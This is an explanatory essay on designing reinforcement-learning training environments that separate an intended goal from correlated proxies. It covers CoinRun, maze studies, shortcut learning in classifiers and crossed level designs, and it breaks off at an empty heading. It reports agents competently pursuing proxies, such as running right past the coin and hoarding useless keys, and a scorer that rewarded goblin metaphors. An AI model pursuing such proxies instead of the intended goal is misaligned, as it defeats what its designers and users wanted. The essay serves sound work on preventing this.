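# Designing training environments that separate an intended concept from its proxies

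## How a reward can teach the wrong concept

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by scoring the results of its actions. The designer writes a rule that awards points, the agent tries different actions, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that the actions that preceded the points become more likely. Because the points are awarded for an outcome, the agent can learn only from experience which feature of the situation earned them. If two features always occurred together in training, the agent cannot tell which one earned the points, and it may learn to pursue the one the designer did not intend.

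The intended concept, or target, is what the designer wants the agent to value. A proxy is a different feature or goal that correlates with the target in training but may stop correlating with it later. When an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a proxy, researchers call this goal misgeneralization. One remedy is to decorrelate the proxy from the target by changing the training cases until the proxy no longer predicts the reward.

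### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that researchers built to measure how well agents handle unseen levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a version in which the agent starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets 10 points for touching the coin, which ends the episode, and no points for anything else. In every training level, the coin is at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

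The trained agent played these levels well. The experimenters then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level, avoiding hazards as competently as before. Its goal turned out to be something like "go right".

The reward was correct, since the agent received it for getting the coin and for nothing else. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on repairing this failure, sets out the problem in notation. Let $R$ be the reward for getting the coin and $R'$ a reward for reaching the right-hand end. On levels with the coin at the end, $R = R'$, so a designer who meant "go right" would have given the same rewards, and a policy that is best for one reward is best for the other.

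### Where the credit goes

The reward function, the policy and the value function are easy to confuse. The reward function is the rule in the training code that takes a situation, an action and the situation that follows, and returns a number. The policy is the agent's learned way of acting, a set of probabilities for each action in each situation. The value function is the agent's learned estimate of how much reward a situation will lead to. Langosco and colleagues used an actor-critic method, in which one part of the system, the critic, learns the value function, and its estimates guide the training of the other part, the actor, which holds the policy. After training, the agent acts on what it has learned, without using the reward function.

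A correct reward can strengthen the wrong concept, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose the critic has two signals, $c$ for "coin nearby" and $e$ for "end wall nearby", and estimates value as $w_c c + w_e e$, with both weights starting at zero. The learning rule changes each weight in proportion to its signal's strength and to the error, which is the reward minus the estimate. At the end of every training level, both signals are on and the reward is 10. If the signals are equally strong, the weights get identical updates until each signal contributes 5 points. The estimate is then correct, so learning stops, even though half the credit has gone to the wall. If the wall's signal is three times as strong as the coin's, its weight grows three times as fast and is multiplied by a stronger signal, so the wall gets 9 of the 10 points.

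The numbers are only illustrative, since real networks learn their own signals, but trained agents do show this kind of competition. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, and trained some agents on two goal objects in succession. When the second object shared a feature with the first, the agent came to value the second object's new feature much less than it otherwise would have, because the old feature already accounted for most of the reward.

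In CoinRun, training seems to have credited the coin with almost none of the reward. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, yet the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. So one correct reward taught two different proxies, being at the wall for the critic and moving right for the actor.

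Brown and Young tested whether agents outside their training conditions pursue something like goals or just behave erratically. They gave each of 108 agents choices between pairs of objects, 276 pairs in all, although training had rewarded the agents for only one object at a time. A single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the pairs held back from the fitting. Nothing in the training required that consistency. At least for these small maze agents, it is reasonable to describe the behavior in terms of preferences.

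### A wrong reward and a wrong lesson

A designer can also write a bad reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this goal misspecification and distinguishes it from goal misgeneralization, which it illustrates with the moved coin. Under a misspecified reward, the agent behaves badly and still scores well, while the CoinRun agent scores poorly in the new levels under the same reward it was trained on.

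In *Reward function design a starter pack*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes traces the problem to the agent's learned value function. An agent that plans ahead generally judges a plan by this function, because the reward arrives only after the plan has run. Training makes the value function approximate the reward, but the approximation can fail in situations unlike those in training. Byrnes gives the example of the many people who refuse a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted, even though the brain's reward system would score the drug as good. They act on their learned estimate, which scores it as bad.

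Deployed systems do not always fit a single category. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how its chatbot models began to use goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality option also scored answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited. The reward was faulty because it directly favored these words, but mentions also rose by nearly the same relative proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward never applied. OpenAI thinks later training on the models' own outputs contributed to the habit.

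### When to expect a proxy

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, the training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, because otherwise it tends to memorize sequences of moves and fail in new levels. Second, there must be a proxy that tracks the target in training but diverges from it later. Both conditions are easily met, because almost every real task calls for varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. They are not sufficient, since an agent might still learn the target. Whether it does depends on its inductive bias, the built-in tendency to pick up some patterns before others.

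The usual kinds of variety in training make an agent more capable without separating the intended concept from its proxy. An algorithm generated CoinRun's levels so that they would differ from one another, but this didn't help while the coin stayed at the end of each level. The failure became less common once the experimenters varied the coin's position.

Recent work on language models fits the idea that skill comes first. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that could search the web or run Python code, using 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. They attached an irrelevant marker, such as a label resembling a web-index reference, to every factual question. When they later put the marker on mathematics problems, the rate of needless searches was up to 39.2 percentage points higher than on the same problems without it. Markers attached to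 the mathematics problems in training caused no comparable rise in needless Python calls on factual questions. Training had raised the agent's accuracy on the factual questions from about 45% to 75%, but had hardly improved it on the mathematics. Yang and colleagues conclude that the false association forms only for a tool the agent has learned to use well, though comparing one task the agent learned with one it did not is weak evidence for a general rule. The wording of the marker also mattered. Code-like markers on the factual questions raised the rate of needless searches by at most 3.5 points.

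Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent may learn a proxy instead of the intended goal because the proxy rests on features that are simpler or favoured by the learner's inductive bias. A proxy can also be denser, meaning that the agent meets it more often than the target and so has more to learn from. They offer density as a possible explanation for an agent's behaviour in a maze game where it collects keys and earns reward only by opening chests with them. Training levels held twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good habit. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced creatures that care more about food and love.

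An agent can learn to rely on a proxy that nobody put in the environment deliberately. In the video game Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions correlate at 99.6%, according to *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). A trained agent that easily beat this opponent could not return the ball once the experimenters hid the opponent from view. This is a loss of skill rather than the competent pursuit of another goal, but it seems to have the same cause, since the paddle's position was as good a guide as the ball's throughout training.

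### The same problem in classifiers

Programs that sort images or texts into categories are trained on labels instead of rewards, but they also learn proxies, which are called shortcuts in this setting. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the locations. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted the category.

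At least three rules fit the training pictures: judge by shape, judge by location, or count white pixels, which works because the moons were smaller. Testing on new pictures from the same source can't distinguish these rules, because shape, location and size coincide in those pictures too. Pictures with random object sizes would show whether a model was counting pixels.

Geirhos and colleagues collect examples from outside the toy setting. Image classifiers recognized cows on grass but missed them on a beach. A pneumonia detector did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals because it had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. They also repeat a colleague's story about rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. They argue that more data of the same kind won't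 fix the problem, because large datasets have systematic biases too, such as most photographs of cows showing them on grass.

### Cases that tell the two apart

What the training set lacks, in all these examples, is a case in which following the proxy earns clearly less than following the target. Such a case is a distinguishing case. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give the idea a precise form. A level, written $\theta$, is one concrete configuration of the environment, such as one maze. Let $R$ be the target reward function, $\tilde{R}$ the proxy, and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ the return that policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$ when $R$ does the counting. The return is a sum of rewards in which later rewards count for less. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for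 the target:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

Training on such a level never penalizes an agent for following the proxy perfectly. A level is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible target return by more than $C$:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \not\subseteq \{\pi : V^{R}(\pi;\theta) \geq \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - C\}.$$

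A policy's regret in a level is how far its return falls short of the best agent's. Suppose a CoinRun level has its coin 50 steps behind the starting point, and each step of delay shrinks the reward by 1%. The best agent then gets about 6 of the coin's 10 points, while an agent that runs right gets nothing and has a regret of about 6. The level is therefore distinguishing for any $C$ below 6.

The word "some" in the definition matters because an agent that follows the proxy can still reach the intended goal by luck. Suppose a mouse that should find cheese has instead learned to run to a corner of its maze, and it can keep running after it eats. If two equally short routes lead to the corner and only one passes the cheese, the mouse may happen to take that one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore call these levels "possibly" distinguishing. Similarly, an agent in CoinRun that ignores the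 coin will still bump into it now and then, so moving the coin does not guarantee a useful lesson. With $C = 0$, every level falls into one class or the other, while a larger $C$ leaves some levels in between, where following the proxy loses a little reward.

The definition assumes a target reward that is correct in the distinguishing levels, and using it requires that the designer can train in those levels. Neither condition always holds. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also notes that even perfectly correct labels do not determine whether a system learns to predict the correct label or the label a human would give.

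### What the designer controls

Byrnes is mainly interested in a hypothetical kind of AI that would learn the way the brain does. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* summarizes his picture of the brain as two interacting systems, one that learns from experience and a mostly hardwired one that supplies the goals and reward signals. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* he writes that future programmers could put whatever they liked in the reward function slot in their source code. They would also choose the training environment. Byrnes works mostly on the reward function, but CoinRun shows why the environment needs separate attention, since no rewriting of "10 points for the coin" would have helped on levels where the coin never moved.

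Designers have four main tools for changing the environment. Variation changes a chosen feature, such as the coin's position, from level to level so that it stops predicting the reward. Procedural generation uses a randomized algorithm to build far more levels than anyone could draw by hand. A counterfactual edit changes one thing about an existing case and sets the reward or label accordingly, so that the old and new versions form a pair. Adversarial search uses a second program to look for levels in which the current agent earns much less than the best possible agent would. An agent that follows a proxy will do badly in exactly the levels where the proxy and the target diverge.

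## Listing the proxies and predicting which one the learner will prefer

Designers have to know that a correlation exists before they can break it, so the first step is to list everything else that is true whenever the reward arrives. When the CoinRun agent touches the coin, it is also at the right-hand end of the level, it is next to a tall wall, and it has spent most of the episode moving right. An agent that pursued any of these would have earned full reward in training. Langosco and colleagues mention heading for a tall, left-facing wall as another explanation for what their agent had learned, and they needed the level with the passable wall to rule this out for the actor.

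A list of possible proxies could be endless, so it helps to work through them by kind. Langosco and colleagues sort their own cases into directions, locations, ambiguous appearances and instrumental goals (steps that are useful only for getting the reward). OpenAI's goblins suggest one more kind, a quirk of the scoring that rewards something nobody meant to encourage.

| Kind of proxy | What to ask | Example |
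|---|---|---|
| Position | Where is the agent when the reward arrives? | The cheese is always in the top right corner |
| Direction | Which way has the agent been moving? | The coin is always to the right |
| Appearance | What does the rewarded object look like, and what surrounds it? | The object is yellow and it is also a line |
| Instrumental step | What does the agent have to do first? | Opening a chest takes a key |
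| Scoring artifact | What else raises the score? | The scorer favours answers that mention goblins |

Unlike the other kinds of proxy, a scoring artifact earns points in every environment, so rearranging the levels won't help until someone fixes the scorer.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a mouse in a maze game, with the cheese always in the top right corner. When they then put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and ran to the corner. An agent trained with the cheese at varying positions in a small region around the corner still relied on the corner, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. A designer should therefore also list things that are usually, but not always, true when the reward arrives.

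### Yellow lines and useless keys

In a second version of the maze, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. The line's location was random, so neither position nor direction predicted the reward. But the agent could still succeed in every training level by going to the yellow object or by going to the line. When then given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem.

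This is goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines. If the designer wanted yellow objects, the agent learned the target. The training reward was the same either way. Listing the proxies makes the designer choose between the two features, which is easy to forget to do when they have always appeared together in training.

The game of keys and chests shows how an instrumental step can become a goal. Each chest uses up one key, and keys were scarce in training, so an agent that concentrated on finding keys and opened chests along the way did well. Once keys were plentiful, the agent still collected keys it didn't need, which delayed its remaining rewards. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the collected keys displayed in the top right corner of the screen, a proxy that few designers would have listed.

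Unlike corners, keys are something the agent needs. A designer can make the corner irrelevant by moving the cheese, but an agent that ignored keys would never open a chest. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) makes a similar distinction for text classifiers. Some shortcuts, such as two sentences sharing the same words, are relevant to the correct label but don't determine it, while others, such as stray exclamation marks, are irrelevant to it. In an experiment on artificial data, relevant shortcuts remained easy to detect in the network's internal signals even when they no longer predicted the label at all, whereas irrelevant ones became harder to detect as the correlation weakened. It helps to mark on the list which proxies the agent will still need to notice, since the designer can only try to stop the agent from valuing these for their own sake.

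### How easily the network can extract a cue

A long list of proxies is more useful if the designer can guess which ones the learner is likely to pick up. The learner's preference seems to depend on how well a proxy predicts the reward, how easily the network can extract it from its input, and how often it appears.

A network can rely on one cue even when another available cue is right more often. In a well-known failure, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another labeled "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences contain the same words. In its training data, shared words went with the label "implies" only 90% of the time. Information about who did what to whom would have been a better guide, and other researchers could recover it from the model's internal representations with more than 90% accuracy.

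To explain such cases, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, measured how easily a model can extract a feature. They trained the model to detect that feature alone and computed the minimum description length, which is the number of bits needed to send someone the correct labels if they already have the inputs and can use the model's predictions as it learns. A low number means the feature is easy to extract, because a model that learns the feature quickly soon predicts most labels, leaving few bits to send.

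Their first test used sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2, which took about 0.4 kilobits. In the easiest task, the target was the presence of the number 1, at 0.29 kilobits, and in the hardest it was a match between the first and last numbers, at about 398 kilobits. In most of the 200,000 training sequences, the target and shortcut were either both present or both absent. The experimenters then replaced some of these with distinguishing cases, which had the shortcut but not the target. With the easiest target, the network made no errors when one training sequence in a thousand was a distinguishing case. With the hardest, it still relied on the shortcut even when distinguishing cases made up a large part of the data.

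Lovering and colleagues found the same pattern in English. They built 20 tasks in which a model had to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one, the target was that the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut was that the sentence begins with a word such as "often". The easier the target was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer distinguishing cases a model needed before it performed almost perfectly. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, two widely used language models of the time. When the target was easier to extract than the shortcut, the models learned it even from data in which the two always occurred together. Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown extractability to be the cause, which would require changing how extractable a feature is and testing whether the model's choice changes.

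A network may also prefer a proxy even when it can detect the target, so a designer who has checked that it can recognize a coin can't assume it will go for coins. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) compared versions of the language model RoBERTa that had read between one million and one billion words. Even the versions that had read little could represent grammatical features when a task required them, but they strongly preferred surface cues, such as whether "the" comes before "a".

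These experiments all used labels. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with rewards. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue film reviews. In one task, each prompt opened with a rating out of ten, and the model earned reward for positive text if the rating was above six and for negative text otherwise. The word "review" appeared before the high ratings. On test prompts where the word and the rating disagreed, the model earned more reward in tasks whose target was relatively easy to extract, which is consistent with the earlier results.

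Adding prompts that had the shortcut but not the target taught the model to ignore the shortcut in those prompts. In most tasks, though, it didn't reliably teach the model to respond to the target when the shortcut was missing. In the hardest task, where half the data contradicted the shortcut, the model may have learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. Cruz and colleagues' results also exclude runs in which training had plainly failed.

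### When an easy cue beats a reliable one

Lovering and colleagues measured the extractability of existing features. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) set extractability themselves when they built their data, so they could change one factor at a time. They call extractability "availability", and they call the share of cases in which a feature gives the right label its "predictivity".

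For each training case, Hermann and colleagues drew two numbers, one for the target and one for the shortcut. The sign of the target's number matched the label in 90% of cases, and the shortcut's did so in at most 90%. They then mixed both numbers into a list of 100 values, which was the network's only input, and multiplied the shortcut's contribution to make it more available. Because the two numbers were correlated, even the best possible classifier would give the shortcut some weight, so they computed that weight and counted as bias only what the network gave beyond it.

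The networks preferred the more available of two equally predictive features. If the difference in availability was large enough, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the target. The bias was stronger in deeper networks and in networks with nonlinear units. Purely linear networks were nearly unbiased, because the two features in these data disagree often enough for a linear learner to find the right weights. In the simple credit calculation for the coin and the wall, a linear learner gives most of the credit to the stronger signal because the coin and the wall never disagree, so no error arises to correct the split.

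For a simplified network with one very wide hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues derived a formula for the bias. Let $a_i$ be the factor that multiplies feature $i$, and let $\mu_i$ measure how far apart the feature's average values are for the two labels, so that a larger $\mu_i$ means a more predictive feature. If $\zeta_i$ is the network's sensitivity to feature $i$, then

$$|\zeta_1| - |\zeta_2| \;\propto\; a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2.$$

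The network relies more on whichever feature has the larger product of signal strength $a$ and $\mu$, which rises with the feature's accuracy. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a $\mu$ of about 1.28, compared with about 0.52 for one that is right 70% of the time. By this formula, the network relies more on the less accurate feature once its signal is about two and a half times as strong. The derivation rests on several approximations, and the difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the measure used, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size.

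In pictures, a feature can be more available simply because it is larger. Hermann and colleagues trained an image classifier on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. When they enlarged the circle to make it four times as available, the classifier relied on the circle's colour even when the square's colour predicted the label better. They also tested a classifier on Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures in which the background, land or water, tends to match the kind of bird. The classifier relied on the background more than its predictive value justified, and it recognized birds better when the experimenters shrank the background or removed its colour. Something similar may have happened in CoinRun, where the wall is tall and the coin is small, but nobody has tested this.

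Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn simple rules over complicated ones that fit as well or better. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks favour features linearly related to the label, sometimes over features that predict it better but relate to it in a more complicated way.

A related effect, gradient starvation, explains why a network may not learn the better feature later. A classifier usually learns from each case in proportion to the gap between 1 and the probability it gives the correct label. At the start, with a probability of 0.5, the gap is 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised the probability to 0.99, the gap is 0.01, and the network learns every other feature, including the target, from that case at a fiftieth of the original rate.

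There is less evidence that frequency matters in its own right. Hermann and colleagues consider repeating a feature within one input as one way to raise its availability, but this doesn't show whether an agent favours a goal because it encounters that goal more often over time. Langosco and colleagues suggest that their agent came to prefer keys because it encountered them more often. This is plausible, but keys were also the scarce resource in training, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

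### What maze agents come to prefer

These results all concern pairs of cues that the experimenters chose. Brown and Young tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone, which is closer to what a designer needs.

Brown and Young used mazes on an eight-by-eight grid, with randomly placed walls and a new maze for every episode. The agent saw the maze as an image. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it, with a limit of 200 steps. The goal had one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring), which makes 12 possible goals. They trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies of every agent further on each of the eight red or black goals, which gave 96 more agents. Another 190 agents trained with a distractor in the maze, an object that earned no points, bringing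 the total to 298.

The tests also used a new colour, green, and two new shapes. This gave 24 objects, or 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. One score per object predicts 89.7% of the held-back choices, excluding near-ties, where the agent chose the two objects almost equally often.

Shape generally mattered more than colour. The cross was the strongest feature. Black was the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black. But the result depended on which features were combined in the training object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

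Agents trained on a second goal also kept valuing the features of the first, even when those features no longer earned reward. If the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more, which reduced the value they gave to the second goal's new feature. The order of the two stages could therefore change the agents' final preferences considerably. Brown and Young note that this resembles gradient starvation, and also blocking in animals, where a signal that already predicts food keeps the animal from learning about a second signal.

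Their prediction method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape, and the agent is more likely to choose the object with the higher value. The method simulates training by adjusting the ten numbers, step by step, so that the simulated agent chooses the goal more often. A matrix $S$, fitted to the behavior of real agents, sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another. If all values start at zero and training runs to completion, an object with features $\phi'$ ends up with the value

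$$V(\phi') = \frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\phi'\cdot SS^{\top}\phi^{(g)}}{\phi^{(g)}\cdot SS^{\top}\phi^{(g)}},$$

where $\phi^{(g)}$ lists the features of the training goal and $\tau$ is a constant that limits how strongly the agent can come to prefer it. The goal itself always ends up with the value $1/\tau$. In a second stage, training adds only what the new goal still lacks to reach $1/\tau$, and it divides that amount among the features in the same proportions as before.

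Putting the published matrix into these formulas gives the following values, as percentages of $1/\tau$:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 33 | 67 | −4 |
| Red diamond | 56 | −14 | 44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 75 | 25 | 42 |

After training on the red diamond, an agent already gives the red cross 42% of its full value because of its colour (56 minus 14). That leaves 58% to learn, and part of that is again assigned to red, so the cross ends up at 25% instead of 67%. The diamond keeps nearly all its value even though it is no longer rewarded. The real agents showed the same pattern, but the matrix was fitted to them, so this is more a check on the formula's form than an independent prediction.

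Over all the agents, the method identified the preferred object in 87.7% of the clear-cut pairs. Its predictions included the chance that the agent would reach neither object, and accuracy fell to 79.0% when Brown and Young excluded that outcome. A version that ignored the order of the training stages did almost as well as the full method, at 87.1%, so the order effects are real but explain little of the variation. More encouragingly for a designer, a version fitted only to agents with one training stage still predicted two-stage agents far better than chance. However, the method needs a good number of trained agents before it can predict anything, and Brown and Young tested it with one kind of network, one learning algorithm and a single run per agent.

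### Guessing in advance

Langosco and colleagues found an agent that followed colour, while Brown and Young found agents that mostly followed shape, even though both trained convolutional networks with the same learning algorithm, PPO, in randomly generated mazes. A designer who had read only one of these papers could easily have predicted the wrong proxy for the other's maze.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Langosco and colleagues tested only one colour against one shape, and their networks and objects differed from Brown and Young's. Even in Brown and Young's mazes, the networks preferred red to the diamond but preferred the cross to red. Asking whether learners prefer colour or shape is probably too coarse, because the preference depends on the particular colours and shapes and how they appear in the environment. Availability may explain some of the preference,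 since a gem could show more yellow on the screen than a thin line, but neither paper tested this.

Measuring availability directly also has limitations. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a cue's measured availability rises with its correlation with the correct label, so a high reading may partly reflect how predictive the cue is. In a test on Waterbirds with two shortcuts, the measure detected the shortcut the network learned before the target but missed the one it learned after. The surplus of land birds in the training data was also a shortcut, since a classifier can do fairly well by guessing "land bird" whenever it is unsure.

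A small trial run is probably a better guide than a general rule about which features networks tend to rely on. The designer can train an agent on the ambiguous levels, then have it choose between objects that each have only one of the target's features, as both maze experiments did. This takes little compute in a small maze but much more for a large model. It also compares only the cues that someone has listed, though a model's mistakes can later reveal others. Until such a trial is run, it seems safer to use predictivity and extractability to decide which proxies to vary first, and to keep the unlikely ones on the list.

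## Choosing what to vary and generating the environments

Once designers have a list of suspected proxies, they need training levels in which those proxies no longer predict the reward. Agents usually need thousands of levels, too many to draw by hand, so designers write a program to generate them.

### How a level generator works

A level generator starts from a seed, a number that fixes every random choice the program makes, so the same seed always gives the same level. Designers can therefore reproduce any level and reserve some seeds for testing. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, which uses a generator of this kind. The generator first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear.

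Generators also need constraints, because random choices can produce a level that can't be finished. Liu and David (2026), in *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments*, use a game in which a fire engine crosses a small grid to reach a goal square while avoiding burning squares. Their program starts from a map drawn by an expert and makes random changes, such as turning a burning square into road. Every map must be solvable, and the program undoes any change that breaks a constraint. It also searches for a set of maps that differ from one another.

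In Liu and David's example, the constraints also keep the start in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right. An agent that learned to drive to the bottom right corner would therefore earn full reward on every map the program can produce, however different the maps look. The fixed goal does no harm for their purpose, which was to make agents learn faster.

Even a sensible constraint can introduce a correlation. Suppose a generator puts the coin on a high or a low platform with equal probability, then discards levels in which the agent can't reach it. If 90% of the low coins are reachable but only 40% of the high ones are, low coins end up in 69% of the remaining levels (0.9 out of 1.3). The designer could instead choose the coin's height first and redraw the rest of the level until it is solvable. That keeps the heights balanced, though levels with high coins will tend to have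 easier terrain. Correlations are therefore worth checking for in the levels that remain after filtering, as well as in the generator's settings.

Domain randomization trains an agent on levels drawn from a fixed random distribution. For each episode, the program draws a value for every parameter and builds a level from those values. The method is standard in robotics. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) explains that designers vary textures, masses, friction and sensor noise in a simulator so that the real world is less likely to fall outside the range the robot trained on. Some variants widen the range as the agent improves, and others let an adversary choose the levels. One reason to use an adversary is that ordinary training maximizes average reward. As Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, a policy that pursues a proxy is nearly optimal by that standard if the levels where it fails are rare.

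### What thousands of levels teach

Cobbe and colleagues wanted to know how many levels an agent needs before it can play new ones. They trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and one on an unlimited supply, which gave it about two million different levels. All the agents got the same amount of practice, 256 million time steps. The experimenters then tested them on levels they had never seen. These are the success rates for the better of their two main network designs:

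| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

An agent trained on 100 levels largely memorized them, while one trained on thousands learned to get past obstacles in general. Agents needed even more variety in a maze game. They solved 68% of new mazes after training on 1,000, and needed 128,000 to reach 99%.

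But the coin was at the far right in all two million levels, and in the test levels too, so an agent that had only learned to go right could have scored just as well. Langosco and colleagues conclude that preventing goal misgeneralization requires diversity "of a different sort".

Varying the coin's position supplies that diversity, and a small range of positions may be enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later collected coins placed anywhere. The designer must also decide how many such levels to include. Cobbe and colleagues had built a version of the game with several coins scattered at random across platforms, where always going right would fail. They intended it as a harder test of exploration and memory, and measured only the agents' scores.

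A randomization method can remove one proxy and leave another untouched. In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) passed most training images through a layer of random weights, redrawn at every training step, which changed colours and textures but kept the layout. They first tested this on a classifier trained only on pictures of bright dogs and dark cats. On dark dogs and bright cats, an ordinary network was right 40% of the time, worse than guessing, because brightness now predicted the wrong answer. With the random layer, accuracy rose to 84%.

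The same experiment shows that varying the right feature isn't enough if the range is too narrow. Colour jitter, a common technique that adjusts brightness, contrast and saturation, raised accuracy only to 43.5%. Most of the dogs were probably still brighter than most of the cats after the adjustment.

Lee and colleagues also used their method in CoinRun, where it raised the success rate in levels with unfamiliar scenery to 58.7%, from 39.8% with an earlier technique that covers parts of the image with coloured rectangles. The coin was always at the right, so recolouring the images would not have discouraged an agent from just going right.

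### Crossing the proxies with the target

The rule for designing the levels is that each suspected proxy must vary independently of the target. In other words, knowing the proxy's value should not help anyone guess the target's:

$$P(\text{target} \mid \text{proxy}) = P(\text{target}).$$

The most thorough way to achieve this is a crossed design, which uses every combination of values equally often. For example, in a modified version of CoinRun, the agent starts in the middle of the level, the coin is at the left or right end, and the episode finishes when the agent reaches either end. The designer suspects three proxies, a tall wall, a group of enemies and a bright background, each of which can also be at either end. The coin and the three proxies have two possible positions each, which gives $2^4 = 16$ kinds of level.

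In 8 of the 16 levels, the wall is at the same end as the coin, so an agent that runs to the wall gets the coin half the time. The same is true of an agent that runs to the enemies or the bright background, or one that always goes right. Combining the cues doesn't help, because each arrangement of wall, enemies and background appears in two levels, one with the coin at the left and one with it at the right.

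A fractional design uses only some of the combinations. Write $+1$ for right and $-1$ for left, let $w$, $e$ and $b$ be the positions of the wall, the enemies and the bright background, and put the coin at

$$c = w \cdot e \cdot b.$$

This leaves eight kinds of level:

| Wall | Enemies | Bright background | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Right | Right | Left | Left |
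| Right | Left | Right | Left |
| Right | Left | Left | Right |
| Left | Right | Right | Left |
| Left | Right | Left | Right |
| Left | Left | Right | Right |
| Left | Left | Left | Left |

Each cue still agrees with the coin in exactly half the levels, and the cues are independent of one another. Even an agent that combines two of the cues can do no better than half.

With all three cues, however, an agent can find the coin every time without looking for it, because the coin is always at the end with an odd number of cues. A network may be unlikely to learn such a strange rule, but a cruder version, "go to the end with fewer cues", is easier to learn and succeeds in six of the eight levels. In the full crossed design, both rules fail half the time.

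The number of combinations saved grows quickly with the number of proxies. Ten two-valued proxies and a target have 2,048 combinations, whereas a design that makes only every pair independent needs just 12. However, the smaller design leaves more combinations of proxies correlated with the target. Simulators rarely need to accept this drawback, because the generator can draw each feature independently and cross them all with no extra work. Fractional designs are more useful when people have to set up each combination by hand, as when they photograph objects or guide a robot through a task.

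Independent draws still leave small correlations by chance, typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in $n$ levels. That is 0.1 for 100 levels and 0.01 for 10,000, so a designer with a small training set should balance the combinations deliberately.

None of this helps with a proxy that the designer didn't think of. The training data's coverage is limited to the proxies that the generator varies independently of the target, whether by design or by luck.

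### Separating texture from shape

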